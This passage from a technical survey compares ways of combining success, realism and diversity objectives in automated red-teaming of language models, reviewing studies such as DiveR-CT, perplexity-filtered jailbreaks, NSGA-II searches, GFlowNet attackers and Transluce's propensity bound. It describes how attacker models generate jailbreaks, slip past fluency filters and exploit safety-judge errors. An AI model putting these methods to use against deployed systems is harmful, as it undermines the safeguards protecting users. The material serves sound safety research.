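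Under idealized conditions, the agent's behaviour over the whole run provably meets the constraints, even though its strategy at any one moment may not. That suits red teaming, where the useful output is the collection of attacks made during training rather than the final attacker. However, the proof assumes fixed reward functions, and a novelty reward changes with every new attack.

The speed at which the multiplier adjusts also matters. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) reimplemented several red-teaming methods in *RedRFT* and found that a badly chosen learning rate made the multiplier swing sharply and destabilized training. Updates were steadier when they depended only on whether the constraint was met, not on the size of the violation.

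### How much variety the constraints added

Zhao and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, as the attacker and a frozen copy of it as the target. Each run made 512,000 queries, and each result is the average of three runs. Variety usually falls as success rises, so they adjusted the fixed weight on success until both methods succeeded about equally often.

They used the Vendi score to measure how much the successful attacks varied in meaning. The score estimates how many effectively different items a sample contains. They took samples of 1,000 and appear to report the score as a fraction of the sample size, so 0.110 would mean about 110 different attacks.

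| Threshold on average success | Success rate (fixed weights) | Success rate (constraints) | Vendi score (fixed weights) | Vendi score (constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.076 | 0.110 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.084 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.083 | 0.128 |

An attacker trained on success alone scored 0.010.

The table overstates the effect of the constraints, because DiveR-CT also changed the novelty measure, comparing each attack with its 16 nearest predecessors instead of the whole history. Further runs separate the effects of the two changes. At a success rate near 0.48, changing only the novelty measure raised the Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102, and then adding the constraints raised it to 0.128. Near 0.69, adding the constraints while keeping the old novelty measure raised the score from 0.084 to 0.117, and the new measure then added only 0.006. So the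 constraints account for more than half of the gain at the lower success rate and most of it at the higher one.

Nearly all of this seems to come from the constraint on success. When Zhao and colleagues put the gibberish penalty back into the sum, the score was 0.120 instead of 0.123, a difference well within the variation between runs. This weakens the support from Zheng and colleagues. In their reimplementation, which also used GPT-2 on both sides, DiveR-CT outperformed the curiosity-driven method, but they constrained only gibberish. The two methods also used different novelty measures, which may explain the result.

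It is also unclear why the constraint on success helps. If the multiplier λ settled at one value, training would be much the same as with a weighted sum that always used that value. The gain therefore presumably comes from λ changing during training, but no run tested this by fixing λ at its average.

### Other judges and stronger targets

An attacker that doesn't need the highest possible score should have less reason to exploit quirks of the judge. To check this, Zhao and colleagues rescored every attack with a second classifier not used in training. The attacker trained on success alone did much worse on the second classifier, and DiveR-CT did better than the fixed-weight method at all three levels of success. They show these results only in a plot. They identify the second classifier as a Danish hate-speech model in the main text but an English one in the appendix. If they used the Danish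 model on these English attacks, the test is weak evidence.

DiveR-CT was next tested on Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), the harder targets on which the fixed-weight method's success rate had dropped sharply. With its threshold at 0.6, DiveR-CT succeeded more often than the fixed-weight method and with more varied attacks, as one would expect if λ rises when attacks fail.

But a rising λ can also drive the attacker towards the classifier's mistakes. In one example, the attacker asked Llama 3 for a joke about a food seller who needs 40 cups of French fries. The reply began by asking why the seller had gone to McDonald's, and the classifier scored it as 94% toxic. If real failures are too rare to satisfy the constraint, λ keeps rising until the attacker finds enough false alarms to satisfy it. If there aren't enough of those either, λ reaches its cap and the attacker is again optimizing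 a weighted sum dominated by success, which encourages mode collapse.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues targeted GPT-2 again but switched the judge to Llama Guard 2, a 2024 safety classifier that covers more kinds of harm. DiveR-CT then found cybersecurity attacks, such as requests to break into databases or obtain passwords. Neither the fixed-weight method nor the attacker trained on success alone found any with the same judge. This is the clearest sign that DiveR-CT finds different kinds of failure and not just more varied wording, although the new novelty measure may partly explain the result. The failures were mild. When asked for a user's password, GPT-2 made up "1234567890", and the judge scored the exchange as 99% unsafe.

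DiveR-CT's attacks also resembled an existing collection of harmful prompts more closely than the fixed-weight method's did. At a success rate near 0.69, the overlap in wording was 0.070 for DiveR-CT and 0.040 for the fixed-weight method. The untrained attacker's prompts overlapped most, at 0.170, but almost none of them worked. Zhao and colleagues also trained the target to refuse each method's attacks, and training on DiveR-CT's attacks gave the best protection against other sets of red-teaming prompts.

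### A limit on the average or on every attack

DiveR-CT constrains only the average success score. An average of 0.7 could mean that every attack scores 0.7, or that 70% succeed completely and 30% fail completely. The results suggest something close to the second pattern. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it scored above 0.5, so the success rate would have been 100% if every attack had scored 0.7, but it was 69%. This pattern also explains why the success rate follows the threshold so closely in the table.

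Failed attacks do little harm because the red team can throw them away, but the same leniency about gibberish is more of a problem. Suppose a tenth of the attacks are pure gibberish and the rest are perfectly clear, which just meets the limit of 0.1. If the gibberish always works and the clear attacks work 10% of the time, 19% of all attacks succeed, and more than half of those successes are gibberish.

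A limit on the average misses the same kind of attack as a weighted sum. In the refund example, suppose the shop wants the most realistic attacks with an average success of at least 0.6. Sending the ordinary question about a late parcel (D) 55% of the time and the contrived role-play (B) 45% of the time gives an average success of 0.60 and an average realism of 0.63. The odd but plausible request (C) has the same success but a realism of only 0.55, so the attacker has no reason to use it. If every attack had to have a success of at least 0.6, the ordinary question would fail and the attacker would choose the odd request.

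A chatbot can meet a limit on its average harm score while still giving unsafe replies. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one reply has a harm score of −10 and another has 5, their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second reply is unsafe. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with a limit on the average, the average harm score fell to −6.9, but only 76.7% of individual replies met the limit.

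They then counted any score below zero as zero, so that very safe replies could no longer offset unsafe ones. The share of replies that met the limit rose to 91.5%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share was lower but rose more, from 45.9% to 68.6%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the weight on the new penalty could only rise during training.

For an attacker, the equivalent penalty would be

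λ · max(0.7 − s, 0)

If scores only have to pass a threshold, an attack that scores 0.95 would earn no more for success than one that scores 0.7, provided both pass. Zhao and colleagues' argument about 0.96 and 0.83 seems to call for this. DiveR-CT's reward still favours the higher score whenever λ is above zero. However, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns that requiring every sample to comply makes training brittle, because the worst violation dominates. Peng and colleagues avoid this by averaging the violations, but 8.5% of their model's replies still broke the limit.

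### What a cut-off on each attack leaves out

If the judge's score measures severity, a cut-off on each attack treats mild and severe failures alike. Suppose a vague hint that a refund might be possible scores 0.7, and a firm promise to refund £1,000 scores 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.7, both pass. If vague hints are ten times easier to provoke, they will probably fill most of the results, and nothing rewards the attacker for turning a hint into a promise. This matters less when the score measures only the judge's confidence.

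Results also tend to cluster just above the threshold. Once an attack passes, the attacker can gain only by improving the other scores, and the easiest way to do that is often to give up some of the success above the threshold.

A search that reports only results above a threshold leaves out anything just below it. With a cut-off of 0.5 on success, the shop would never see the ordinary question about a late parcel, which scores 0.35, even though customers send such questions every day. The search would treat it the same as the question about opening hours, which scores 0.03. The judge may also be unable to score reliably enough to separate results close to the cut-off, since an attack that scores 0.49 today might score 0.51 if the judge read it again.

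### How a fluency cut-off changed the ranking of attacks

A cut-off can also apply to fluency, and its effect depends heavily on when the search applies it. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested this on five attack methods. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text, and used the counts to calculate the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens in an attack. The attack failed if any stretch reached a perplexity of 38,276, a limit they chose so that 99.9% of natural stretches would pass. A fluent opening therefore couldn't make up for a garbled ending, as it could if perplexity were averaged over the whole message.

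The experiments used 300 harmful requests and ten models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives average success rates without the cut-off, with the cut-off applied to finished attacks, and with the cut-off applied at each step, where the search accepted only changes that passed.

| Method | No cut-off | Cut-off afterwards | Cut-off during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (PRS) | 89% | 0% | 82% |
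| Gradient-guided search (GCG) | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| Evolutionary search (AutoDAN) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| Rewriting by a language model (PAIR) | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Beam search (BEAST) | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Filtering the finished attacks reversed the ranking. The two strongest methods, which normally produce gibberish, fell to the bottom, and the three designed to produce fluent text ranked highest. When the methods searched within the limit, the original order returned. A red team that only filtered at the end would wrongly conclude that fluent attacks rarely work on these models, because it had not searched for the ones that do.

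The surviving attacks tend to score just under the perplexity limit. For random search against Llama 2 7B, the median perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the cutoff. These attacks used common pairs of words but still weren't sentences, as in "people mention place daily life". They pass as fluent only because the score measures pairs of tokens, and any reader would notice the problem.

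A stricter limit blocks more attacks but also rejects more natural text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit so that only 95% of natural stretches passed, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate against Llama 2 7B, compared with about 62% under the original limit. The stricter limit also rejects one natural stretch in twenty, and a long message contains many stretches, so it is more likely to include one that fails.

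Even at the lenient threshold, the filter rejected some ordinary text. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests into other languages and ran them through the filter with no attack added. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals, but 29% of the German versions and 68.7% of the Finnish ones, because the text used for the counts was mostly English. It rejected none of the Korean or Chinese versions. A search that used this threshold to keep its attacks realistic would therefore miss many of the failures that Finnish speakers encounter.

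## What is found and missed when the search keeps a Pareto front?

A Pareto search lets an engineer wait until the end to decide how much realism matters, whereas weights or thresholds require that decision before the search has found anything. The search keeps every attack that no other attack dominates, where dominating means scoring at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The engineer then chooses from this front.

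### How NSGA-II decides what to keep

The most common method is NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm from 2002. Each round has four steps:

1. Make new attacks by altering or combining the ones in the pool, and score them.
2. Sort the old and new attacks together into fronts. The first front holds the attacks that nothing dominates, the second holds those that only first-front attacks dominate, and so on.
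3. Fill the next pool from the first front, then the second, until a front is too big to fit.
4. From that front, take the attacks with the most empty space around them.

The algorithm measures this space by crowding distance. For each score, it divides the gap between an attack's two neighbours on the front by the range of that score, then adds up the results across scores. The attacks at the two ends have a neighbour on only one side, so the algorithm gives them an infinite distance and selects them first.

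In the refund example, five attacks are on the first front, and only the request for a refund on one shoe is on the second. If the pool has room for three, the gibberish suffix and the question about opening hours get in automatically because they are at the ends of the front. The third place goes to the odd request about somebody else's gift, which has a larger crowding distance (1.22) than the late parcel (1.07) or the role-play (0.93). Keeping that request is a real advantage, because no weighted sum could pick it. But the other two places go to gibberish and a question that hardly ever makes the chatbot fail.

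The judge's scale still matters, because crowding distance depends on the size of the scores and not just their order. If the pool has room for four, the fourth place goes to the late parcel, but it goes to the role-play when the lenient judge's square-root scores are used.

Crowding distance also compares attacks by their scores rather than their text. It therefore places two attacks that exploit unrelated flaws close together if their scores are similar, and two versions of the same trick far apart if one is more fluent.

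### Pareto searches against language models

*BlackDAN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used NSGA-II to evolve jailbreak prompts by swapping sentences between prompts and replacing words with synonyms. One score was the log-probability that the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 gave to the reply being unsafe. The other was how close the reply's meaning was to the harmful question, since a target model can avoid refusing and still say nothing relevant. The paper also lists stealth as an aim, but neither score measured how natural the prompt was.

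The single-objective baseline, which used only the unsafe-reply score, succeeded on 93.1% of requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 95.4% for the version with both scores. The two-score version also did better against models that accept images. These comparisons show that the relevance score helped, but not whether Pareto ranking works better than adding the two scores, because the baseline used only one of them.

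The success rates also depend heavily on the measure. These rates count a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Against GPT-4, BlackDAN achieved 71.4% on this measure, but only 28.0% when a GPT-4 judge scored the replies. PAIR, the older prompt-rewriting method, achieved 30.0% with the same judge.

*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced EvoJail, which searches for "long-tail" attacks, meaning inputs unlike most of what the target saw in training. For each attack, a language model writes and revises two short programs, one that scrambles a harmful request and one that tells the target how to unscramble it. The search compares attacks on their success rate and on the fluency of the target's reply, measured by perplexity. The fluency score therefore doesn't measure whether anybody would send the prompt, which usually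 looks like nonsense.

An evaluation compared EvoJail with six existing attack methods on 18 test cases, with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano as targets. The measure was hypervolume, the area of the score plot that a set of attacks dominates. EvoJail had the largest hypervolume in 15 cases. In the other three, all on GPT-4.1 Nano, it lost to CodeAttack, a hand-designed method.

This is weak evidence for Pareto ranking. The comparison included no version of EvoJail that used a single score or a sum, and hypervolume rewards a good spread on the same two scores that EvoJail optimized. EvoJail also chose parents purely by success rate about half the time, so it didn't rely on dominance alone.

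The evidence that the attacks complemented each other is stronger. As the researchers combined more of them, from 3 up to 16, and kept the best result for each request, the success rate kept rising, though by less each time. The later attacks must therefore have worked on some requests where the earlier ones failed.

Rewarding the fluency of replies is odd because a polite refusal is also fluent. An attack that the target always refuses could stay on the Pareto front just because the refusals are fluent. Vague replies can be fluent too. In one printed example, the target receives an EvoJail prompt about how to throw a friend's phone in a river and blame someone else. It replies with a five-step plan that mostly recommends gathering information, setting milestones and evaluating the outcome.

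### Measuring the trade-offs between attackers

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, compared whole attackers instead of individual attacks. This allowed them to measure diversity too. Their method doesn't sort attacks into fronts. It generates thousands of attacks for each of 14 safety policies, such as those on violent crime or privacy, and then trains the attacker to prefer the ones that worked. They measured:

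- **Coverage:** the share of policies for which more than 10% of attacks succeeded.
- **Diversity:** the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful attacks on each policy.
- **Fidelity:** the perplexity of real users' messages divided by the perplexity of the attacks, so a higher figure means more natural attacks. The language model that measured perplexity had been trained on real messages.

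The attacker was Gemma 3 27B and the target was Llama 3.1 8B. An attack counted as successful only if the judge marked all five of the target's replies as unsafe.

| Attacker | Policies covered (of 14) | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, steered towards real users' wording | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Untrained, asked for new topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
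| Trained on successful attacks | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained with near-duplicates removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained with extra examples of natural attacks | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained with both changes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Each control trades attack success for another objective. Hu and colleagues steered the untrained attacker by mixing its next-word probabilities with those of a model trained on real users' messages. Giving that model a weight of 0.2 raised fidelity slightly but cut the success rate by two-fifths. They encouraged new topics by showing the attacker an earlier success and asking for something different, which increased the number of topics but again lowered success.

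The success rate fell less when the same goals were part of the training. Removing near-duplicates from the training examples nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by only 3.7 percentage points. Adding pairs of successful attacks, with the more natural one marked as better, raised fidelity from 0.433 to 0.553 and lowered the success rate by 5.3 points. But it also reduced the number of topics, as steering had done.

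The attacker trained with both changes beats all three untrained ones on every measure. None of the four trained attackers dominates another, so choosing between them requires deciding which measures matter most. Hu and colleagues call their results Pareto-optimal, but the table can only show that no tested version does better on every measure. The number of topics depends on how finely the clustering method divides them, although removing near-duplicates helped at every setting they tried.

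### Useless attacks at the ends of the front

Any prompt with the highest score on one criterion stays on the front unless another prompt matches that score and does better on another criterion. The most fluent prompt can therefore stay even if it never causes a failure. NSGA-II also uses such prompts as parents, so it spends part of its query budget on variations of them.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) ran a rare controlled test of Pareto ranking in *TESTNAV*. They damaged images, questions and programming tasks in up to four ways at once, such as adding noise or typing errors. Each type of damage had six levels, including none, which gave 1,296 combinations. They scored each combination on how far the tested model's performance dropped and on fidelity, here meaning how closely the damaged inputs resembled the originals. They tested every combination beforehand, so they knew the true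 front.

They then compared NSGA-II with a genetic algorithm that had the same settings but ranked combinations by the smaller of the two scores. The table shows how quickly each search found the true front, on a scale where 1 is immediate and random search gets about 0.5. Each cell has two figures, one for each way they measured fidelity.

| Task | Combinations on the true front | NSGA-II | Ranking by the smaller score |
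|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 27 and 27 | 0.70 and 0.69 | 0.54 and 0.55 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 13 and 12 | 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.69 and 0.71 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 20 and 17 | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 24 and 30 | 0.70 and 0.69 | 0.64 and 0.63 |

NSGA-II did better than ranking by the smaller score on the four largest fronts and worse on the four smallest. The test favoured NSGA-II, because ranking by the smaller score rewards combinations that do well on both objectives and gives no reward for finding the ends of the front. Arif and colleagues had also chosen the shared settings based on how well NSGA-II did on these same tasks.

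They also searched on one score at a time. Searching for damage alone did badly, with results from 0.19 to 0.38. Searching for fidelity alone gave results from 0.61 to 0.77, and its best result was higher than any of NSGA-II's, even though this search ignored whether the model failed. The likely reason is that many combinations on the front barely change the input. A search can therefore find most of a front without finding most of the serious failures.

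A simple remedy is to require a minimum success score before sorting. In the refund example, a minimum of 0.3 would remove the question about opening hours and leave the other four attacks on the front. Removing the gibberish suffix would also require a minimum realism score, so the engineer would again have to choose thresholds.

### Failures that another attack slightly beats

Suppose a seventh message makes the shop's chatbot reveal another customer's address, and it scores 0.59 for success and 0.54 for realism. The request about somebody else's gift scores 0.60 and 0.55, so it dominates the new message. The sort has no information about which flaw each attack exposes, so the final front would leave out a serious privacy flaw. The difference of 0.01 on each score that excluded it could easily be noise from the judge.

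In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue from geometry that a search aimed at the Pareto front tends to miss failures away from it. With two scores, the failures usually fill an area of the plot, while the front is only a line along its edge.

They tested this on an automated valet parking system in a simulator. The search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian stepped out. It scored each run on how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast the car was going at that point. To map the failures, they first ran 15,625 simulations at evenly spaced settings, which took about 43 hours. They then measured the average distance from each known failure to the nearest one found by a search, counting all the failures found during the search, not just those on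 the final front.

With 2,000 simulations per run and ten runs of each method, NSGA-II covered the failures less well than random search under the loosest definition of failure and about as well under the stricter ones. In a second test, on software that reads handwritten digits, random search was better under all three definitions. Adding a score for distance from earlier finds and regularly replacing the worst candidates with random ones closed 52.1% of the gap on average, but NSGA-II still didn't beat random search.

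These results may not apply where failures are very rare. Random search can cover a space with three variables fairly well in 2,000 attempts, but it found no failures in the aircraft encounters described earlier. A directed search may be necessary to find the first failure, even if it maps the rest poorly. One alternative is to keep an archive of the best attack of each kind, comparing attacks only with others of the same kind.

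### Why adding scores weakens the comparison

One attack dominates another only if it is at least as good on every score, so dominance becomes rarer as scores are added. We can calculate how quickly it becomes rarer for random attacks with independent scores and no ties.

With two scores, list 100 attacks from the most to the least successful. Only an attack higher on the list can dominate a given attack, and it does so if it is also more realistic. The attack in position i is therefore on the front only if it is the most realistic of the first i, which has a probability of 1/i. The expected size of the front is

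1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

With three scores, the attack in position i has to be on the front of the first i attacks for the other two scores. That front has an expected size of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, written H(i), and each of the i attacks is equally likely to be on it. The probability is therefore H(i)/i, and summing over all 100 positions gives about 14.3. Repeating the argument gives the rest of the table.

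| Number of independent scores | Expected number of 100 attacks on the front |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 6 | 59 |

The curiosity-driven reward added six scores together. With that many scores kept separate, more than half of a random pool would be on the first front. If the next pool holds 50 attacks, crowding distance will usually decide which attacks fill all 50 places, so the search will favour unusual combinations of scores over good ones.

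Real scores are seldom independent. Compared with the front for independent scores, the Pareto front is smaller when scores tend to rise together and larger when they conflict, as success and realism often do. If two scores are perfectly opposed, every attack is on the front.

### Summed and separate objectives in software testing

Engineers who know the right weights may still find better solutions by leaving them out of the search. In *The Weights can be Harmful*, Chen and Li (2022) made 604 comparisons between weighted and Pareto search across 38 software engineering problems. The weighted search optimized the weighted total directly. The Pareto search looked for the whole front, and Chen and Li then used the same weights to pick one solution from it. Given enough time, the Pareto search found a significantly better solution in up to 77% of cases, even though the weighted total was the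 measure of quality.

Chen and Li suggest that a weighted search gets stuck more easily because it discards candidates with a low total, including some that are close to a much better solution. The gibberish suffix, for example, has a lower total than the role-play but might be a few edits away from a readable prompt that works just as well. A Pareto search would keep the suffix long enough to try those edits. However, the weighted search reached a reasonable solution sooner, so it may suit a red team with few queries. One of the two Pareto methods in the study also used many sets of weights at once, so the results don't reflect dominance alone.

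*Incremental Control Dependency Frontier Exploration for Many-Criteria Test Case Generation* (Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella, 2018) compares summed and separate objectives when generating tests for 180 pieces of Java code. The median piece had 405 goals, such as running a particular line or triggering an error. One method summed progress on all the goals into a single score. Another treated each goal as a separate objective. A third also kept the goals separate but introduced each one only once the tests had reached the code leading to it.

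Panichella and colleagues compared the methods by planting small faults in the code and counting how many the finished tests detected, a measure the search had not used. The summed method detected 23% of the faults, the separate method 27% and the staged method 29%. The staged method did significantly better than the summed one on 97 of the 180 pieces of code and significantly worse on 4.

Part of the difference may arise because the summed method evolved whole sets of tests while the other two evolved individual tests. Comparing the separate and staged methods avoids this problem, and the staged method was better on 55 pieces and worse on 25. The separate method also supplemented dominance with a rule that favours the most promising tests. Panichella and colleagues note that ordinary dominance would have left too many tests on the front, many of them no help in reaching new goals.

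These results don't transfer directly to a search that scores success and realism. The extremes of the front are worth keeping in software testing because a test that runs one difficult line of code is useful even if it does nothing else, but an extremely fluent prompt that never works isn't useful. A closer equivalent in red teaming would be a separate success score for each kind of harm, so that an attack that exposes only a privacy flaw could be kept. But with 14 independent scores, one for each policy in Jailbreak-Zero, on average fewer than one attack in a hundred would be dominated by another, so the search would need something like Panichella's extra rule to choose between them.

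## How does the measure of realism change which failures are found?

The realism scores in the refund example were taken as given, but a different measure of realism can change the results even under the same combining rule. For text, the measure that takes the least compute is the reference likelihood from an ordinary language model.

### How an added penalty becomes a product

Designers often train an attacker on its success score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. As before, q(x) is the probability that the attacker proposes input x, and ref(x) is the reference likelihood. With a penalty weight of β, training tries to maximize the average, over the inputs the attacker proposes, of

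s(x) − β·log(q(x)/ref(x))

The average of log(q(x)/ref(x)) is the divergence of the attacker from the reference model. It is zero when the two match and grows as they become more different.

This looks like a weighted sum, but the attacker that maximizes it follows a product. Since s(x) is the same as β·log(exp(s(x)/β)), the two terms merge into one logarithm:

−β·log( q(x) / (ref(x)·exp(s(x)/β)) )

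Let Z be the total of ref(x)·exp(s(x)/β) over all inputs. Dividing each value by Z gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Call them p*(x). The average that training maximizes is now

β·log Z − β·(divergence of q from p*)

The attacker can't change Z, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when q equals p*. The ideal attacker therefore proposes each input with probability

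ref(x)·exp(s(x)/β) / Z

Suppose a harmless question has a reference likelihood of one in 10⁸, and an attack that always works has a reference likelihood of one in 10¹⁴. With β at 0.1, full success multiplies an input's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The question starts out a million times as likely as the attack, so the ideal attacker still asks it about 45 times as often as it tries the attack. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the ideal attacker tries the attack about 485 times as often as it asks the question.

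The attacker can still propose the harmless question because exp(0) is 1, so an input that never works keeps its full reference likelihood. Rewarding the logarithm of success avoids this, because the multiplier becomes s(x)^(1/β), which is zero when success is zero. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, used a reward of this kind to make Llama 3.1 8B produce a chosen reply. They point out that with weights of 1, the ideal attacker samples from a Bayesian posterior, meaning that it proposes each prompt with the probability that this prompt was the one used, given that the prompt came from the reference model and the chosen reply appeared. The truck testers sought the same kind of distribution when they sampled collisions in proportion to their probability.

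Li and colleagues also split the penalty in two, with one weight on variety (b₁) and another on fluency (b₂). By the same derivation, the reference likelihood enters as ref(x)^(b₂/b₁). The curiosity-driven attacker's entropy bonus and closeness penalty together put a weight of 0.011 on variety and 0.001 on likelihood, so the reference likelihood was raised only to the power 1/11. This term would penalize an input a million times less likely than another by a factor of only 3.5.

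All this describes the best possible attacker, which training may not produce. Li and colleagues found that when variety and fluency had equal weights, some attackers mostly asked the target to repeat the desired text, although the best attacker under that formula would use a wide range of prompts.

### Why long and specific requests lose out

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker to sample from a product directly. They used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a training method that makes a model produce each item with probability proportional to its reward. The method compares the logarithm of the attacker's probability for a prompt with the logarithm of the reward, allowing for one constant that it learns along the way, and reduces the squared difference. If the difference reached zero for every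 prompt, the attacker would sample in exact proportion. The reward was

s(x)^(1/β) · ref(x)^(1/γ)

where s is the judge's probability that the reply is toxic, averaged on a logarithmic scale over several replies. Lowering β makes success count for more, and lowering γ does the same for likelihood.

Lee and colleagues give three prompts to show how hard it is to balance the two factors.

| Subject of the prompt | Log of the success factor | Log of the likelihood factor |
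|---|---|---|
| Forging credit card rewards for phishing software | −0.06 | −83.09 |
| Extracting chemicals from mixtures of THC and alcohol | −0.01 | −87.53 |
| Disrupting the work of a pharmacy | −0.04 | −25.96 |

The success factors are nearly equal, at 0.94, 0.99 and 0.96. But an attacker that sampled in proportion to the product of the factors would propose the pharmacy prompt about 6 × 10²⁴ times as often as the one about credit cards. In practice, it would never propose the other two prompts.

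Part of the gap comes from length, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers it. The credit card prompt has 17 words and the pharmacy prompt has 10. If the pharmacy prompt had 17 words and were just as predictable per word, its log-likelihood would be about −44, so length accounts for roughly 18 of the 57 points between them. The other 39 come from less predictable wording, which is sometimes clumsy and sometimes just specific.

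Real messages are often long and specific too. If a customer gives an order number, two dates and the courier's name, a language model will give that exact message a tiny probability, even though messages of that kind may make up much of the shop's traffic. Multiplying by the likelihood of the whole text therefore under-samples any failure that only a detailed message triggers. Averaging the log-likelihood per word would remove the effect of length, but it would let the attacker raise its score by padding a strange request with predictable text.

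Changing β and γ only replaces one problem with another. Lee and colleagues expect a much lower β to make the attacker exploit the classifier's mistakes, and a low γ to produce natural prompts that fail as attacks.

### Keeping everything above two thresholds

Only 11.6% of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model with safety training. Lee and colleagues then added a second stage. During the first stage, they had stored every prompt whose success and likelihood both passed set thresholds. They went back to the original attacker and trained it to imitate the stored prompts, counting each one equally.

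Thresholds treat the three prompts in the table very differently than a product does. If the minimum log-likelihood were −90, all three would pass and the attacker would learn equally from each. With a minimum of −80, only the pharmacy prompt would pass.

| Attacker trained against Gemma-2b-it | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 90.8% on one, 0% on nine |
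| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then retraining | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

The attacker in the first row had the highest success rate but was the least useful. It wrote almost the same prompt every time, so its 98.5% success rate represents a single finding, and that prompt worked on only one of the other ten models, Mistral-7B. Its reward included a divergence penalty, but this evidently didn't keep its prompts varied. With a very small β, even the ideal attacker is close to collapse. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 in success makes a prompt 22,000 times as likely.

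The jump from 11.6% to 85.2% does not isolate the effect of using thresholds instead of products, because the second stage also replaced the GFlowNet objective with plain imitation, restarted from the original model, and drew on prompts from the whole of training instead of relying on the attacker's final state. It trained only on prompts that had already worked. Runs in which Lee and colleagues changed only β are better evidence for the second stage as a whole. In those runs, the GFlowNet attacker lost either variety or success depending on the setting, while the retrained attacker did reasonably well on both across the range.

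Thresholds can only select from the prompts that the first search found. Against Llama 2 7B, the GFlowNet stage produced 9,021 prompts that passed both thresholds, and retraining on them gave a success rate of 62.7%. When Lee and colleagues used the curiosity-driven method for the first stage instead, no prompts passed both thresholds, so they had none to use for retraining.

Storing the two scores separately also helped with attacking a new target. The researchers rescored the stored prompts for success against that target, kept the old likelihoods, and filtered again. This worked considerably better than reusing the old attacker, and retraining took about two hours, compared with more than a day and a half for the original search.

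### A bound that scores the reply

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used a likelihood for a different purpose. It trained attackers to write realistic prompts that bring out rare behaviours. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, reports that the attackers found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Their reward was the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly the target's replies fit a written description.

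The bound deals with the silence that makes products hard to learn from, when every attempt scores zero. As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, the search takes its replies from a modified copy of the target that shows the behaviour readily, then corrects for how likely the real target was to give the same reply. In outline, the reward is the average of

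judge's score + log(probability under the real target / probability under the modified copy)

Suppose the modified copy gives a harmful reply that the real target is a million times less likely to give. The correction is log(10⁻⁶), or −13.8. If the attacker rewords its prompt so that the real target is only ten thousand times less likely to give that reply, the correction shrinks to −9.2. The attacker therefore gets a signal that the new wording is better, even though the real target has not yet produced a harmful reply.

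The likelihood here is that of the target's reply. The bound has no term for whether anybody would send the prompt, so the realism of Transluce's prompts has to come from elsewhere in the training. Burzyński and colleagues used the same bound to train attackers that write jailbreaks, which shows how little it constrains the prompt.

A later catalogue from the lab, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), lists more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each set off by a single prompt. In one, a user who has spent three hours scrubbing the kitchen floor asks for a good grout cleaner, and the model adds a sexual advance to its advice. Some of the behaviours appear in 1% of replies to the prompt and others in nearly all, but these rates don't measure how many people will send such a prompt. The grout message reads like an ordinary question, but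 in it the user also claims to be "a total mess and getting so dirty", and a search that tries enough wordings will tend to keep the ones with a double meaning.

An early version of the judge wrongly counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouraging self-harm, and Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated searches often exploit flaws like this. So over several rounds, people labelled what the search had found, and a language model revised the judge's instructions to match their labels.

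### Realism as a filter and as a reported score

Anthropic's Petri uses realism as a filter in its search. The attacker, called the auditor, follows a short written scenario through a long simulated conversation, playing the user and inventing the output of any tools. A judge then scores the transcript for several kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

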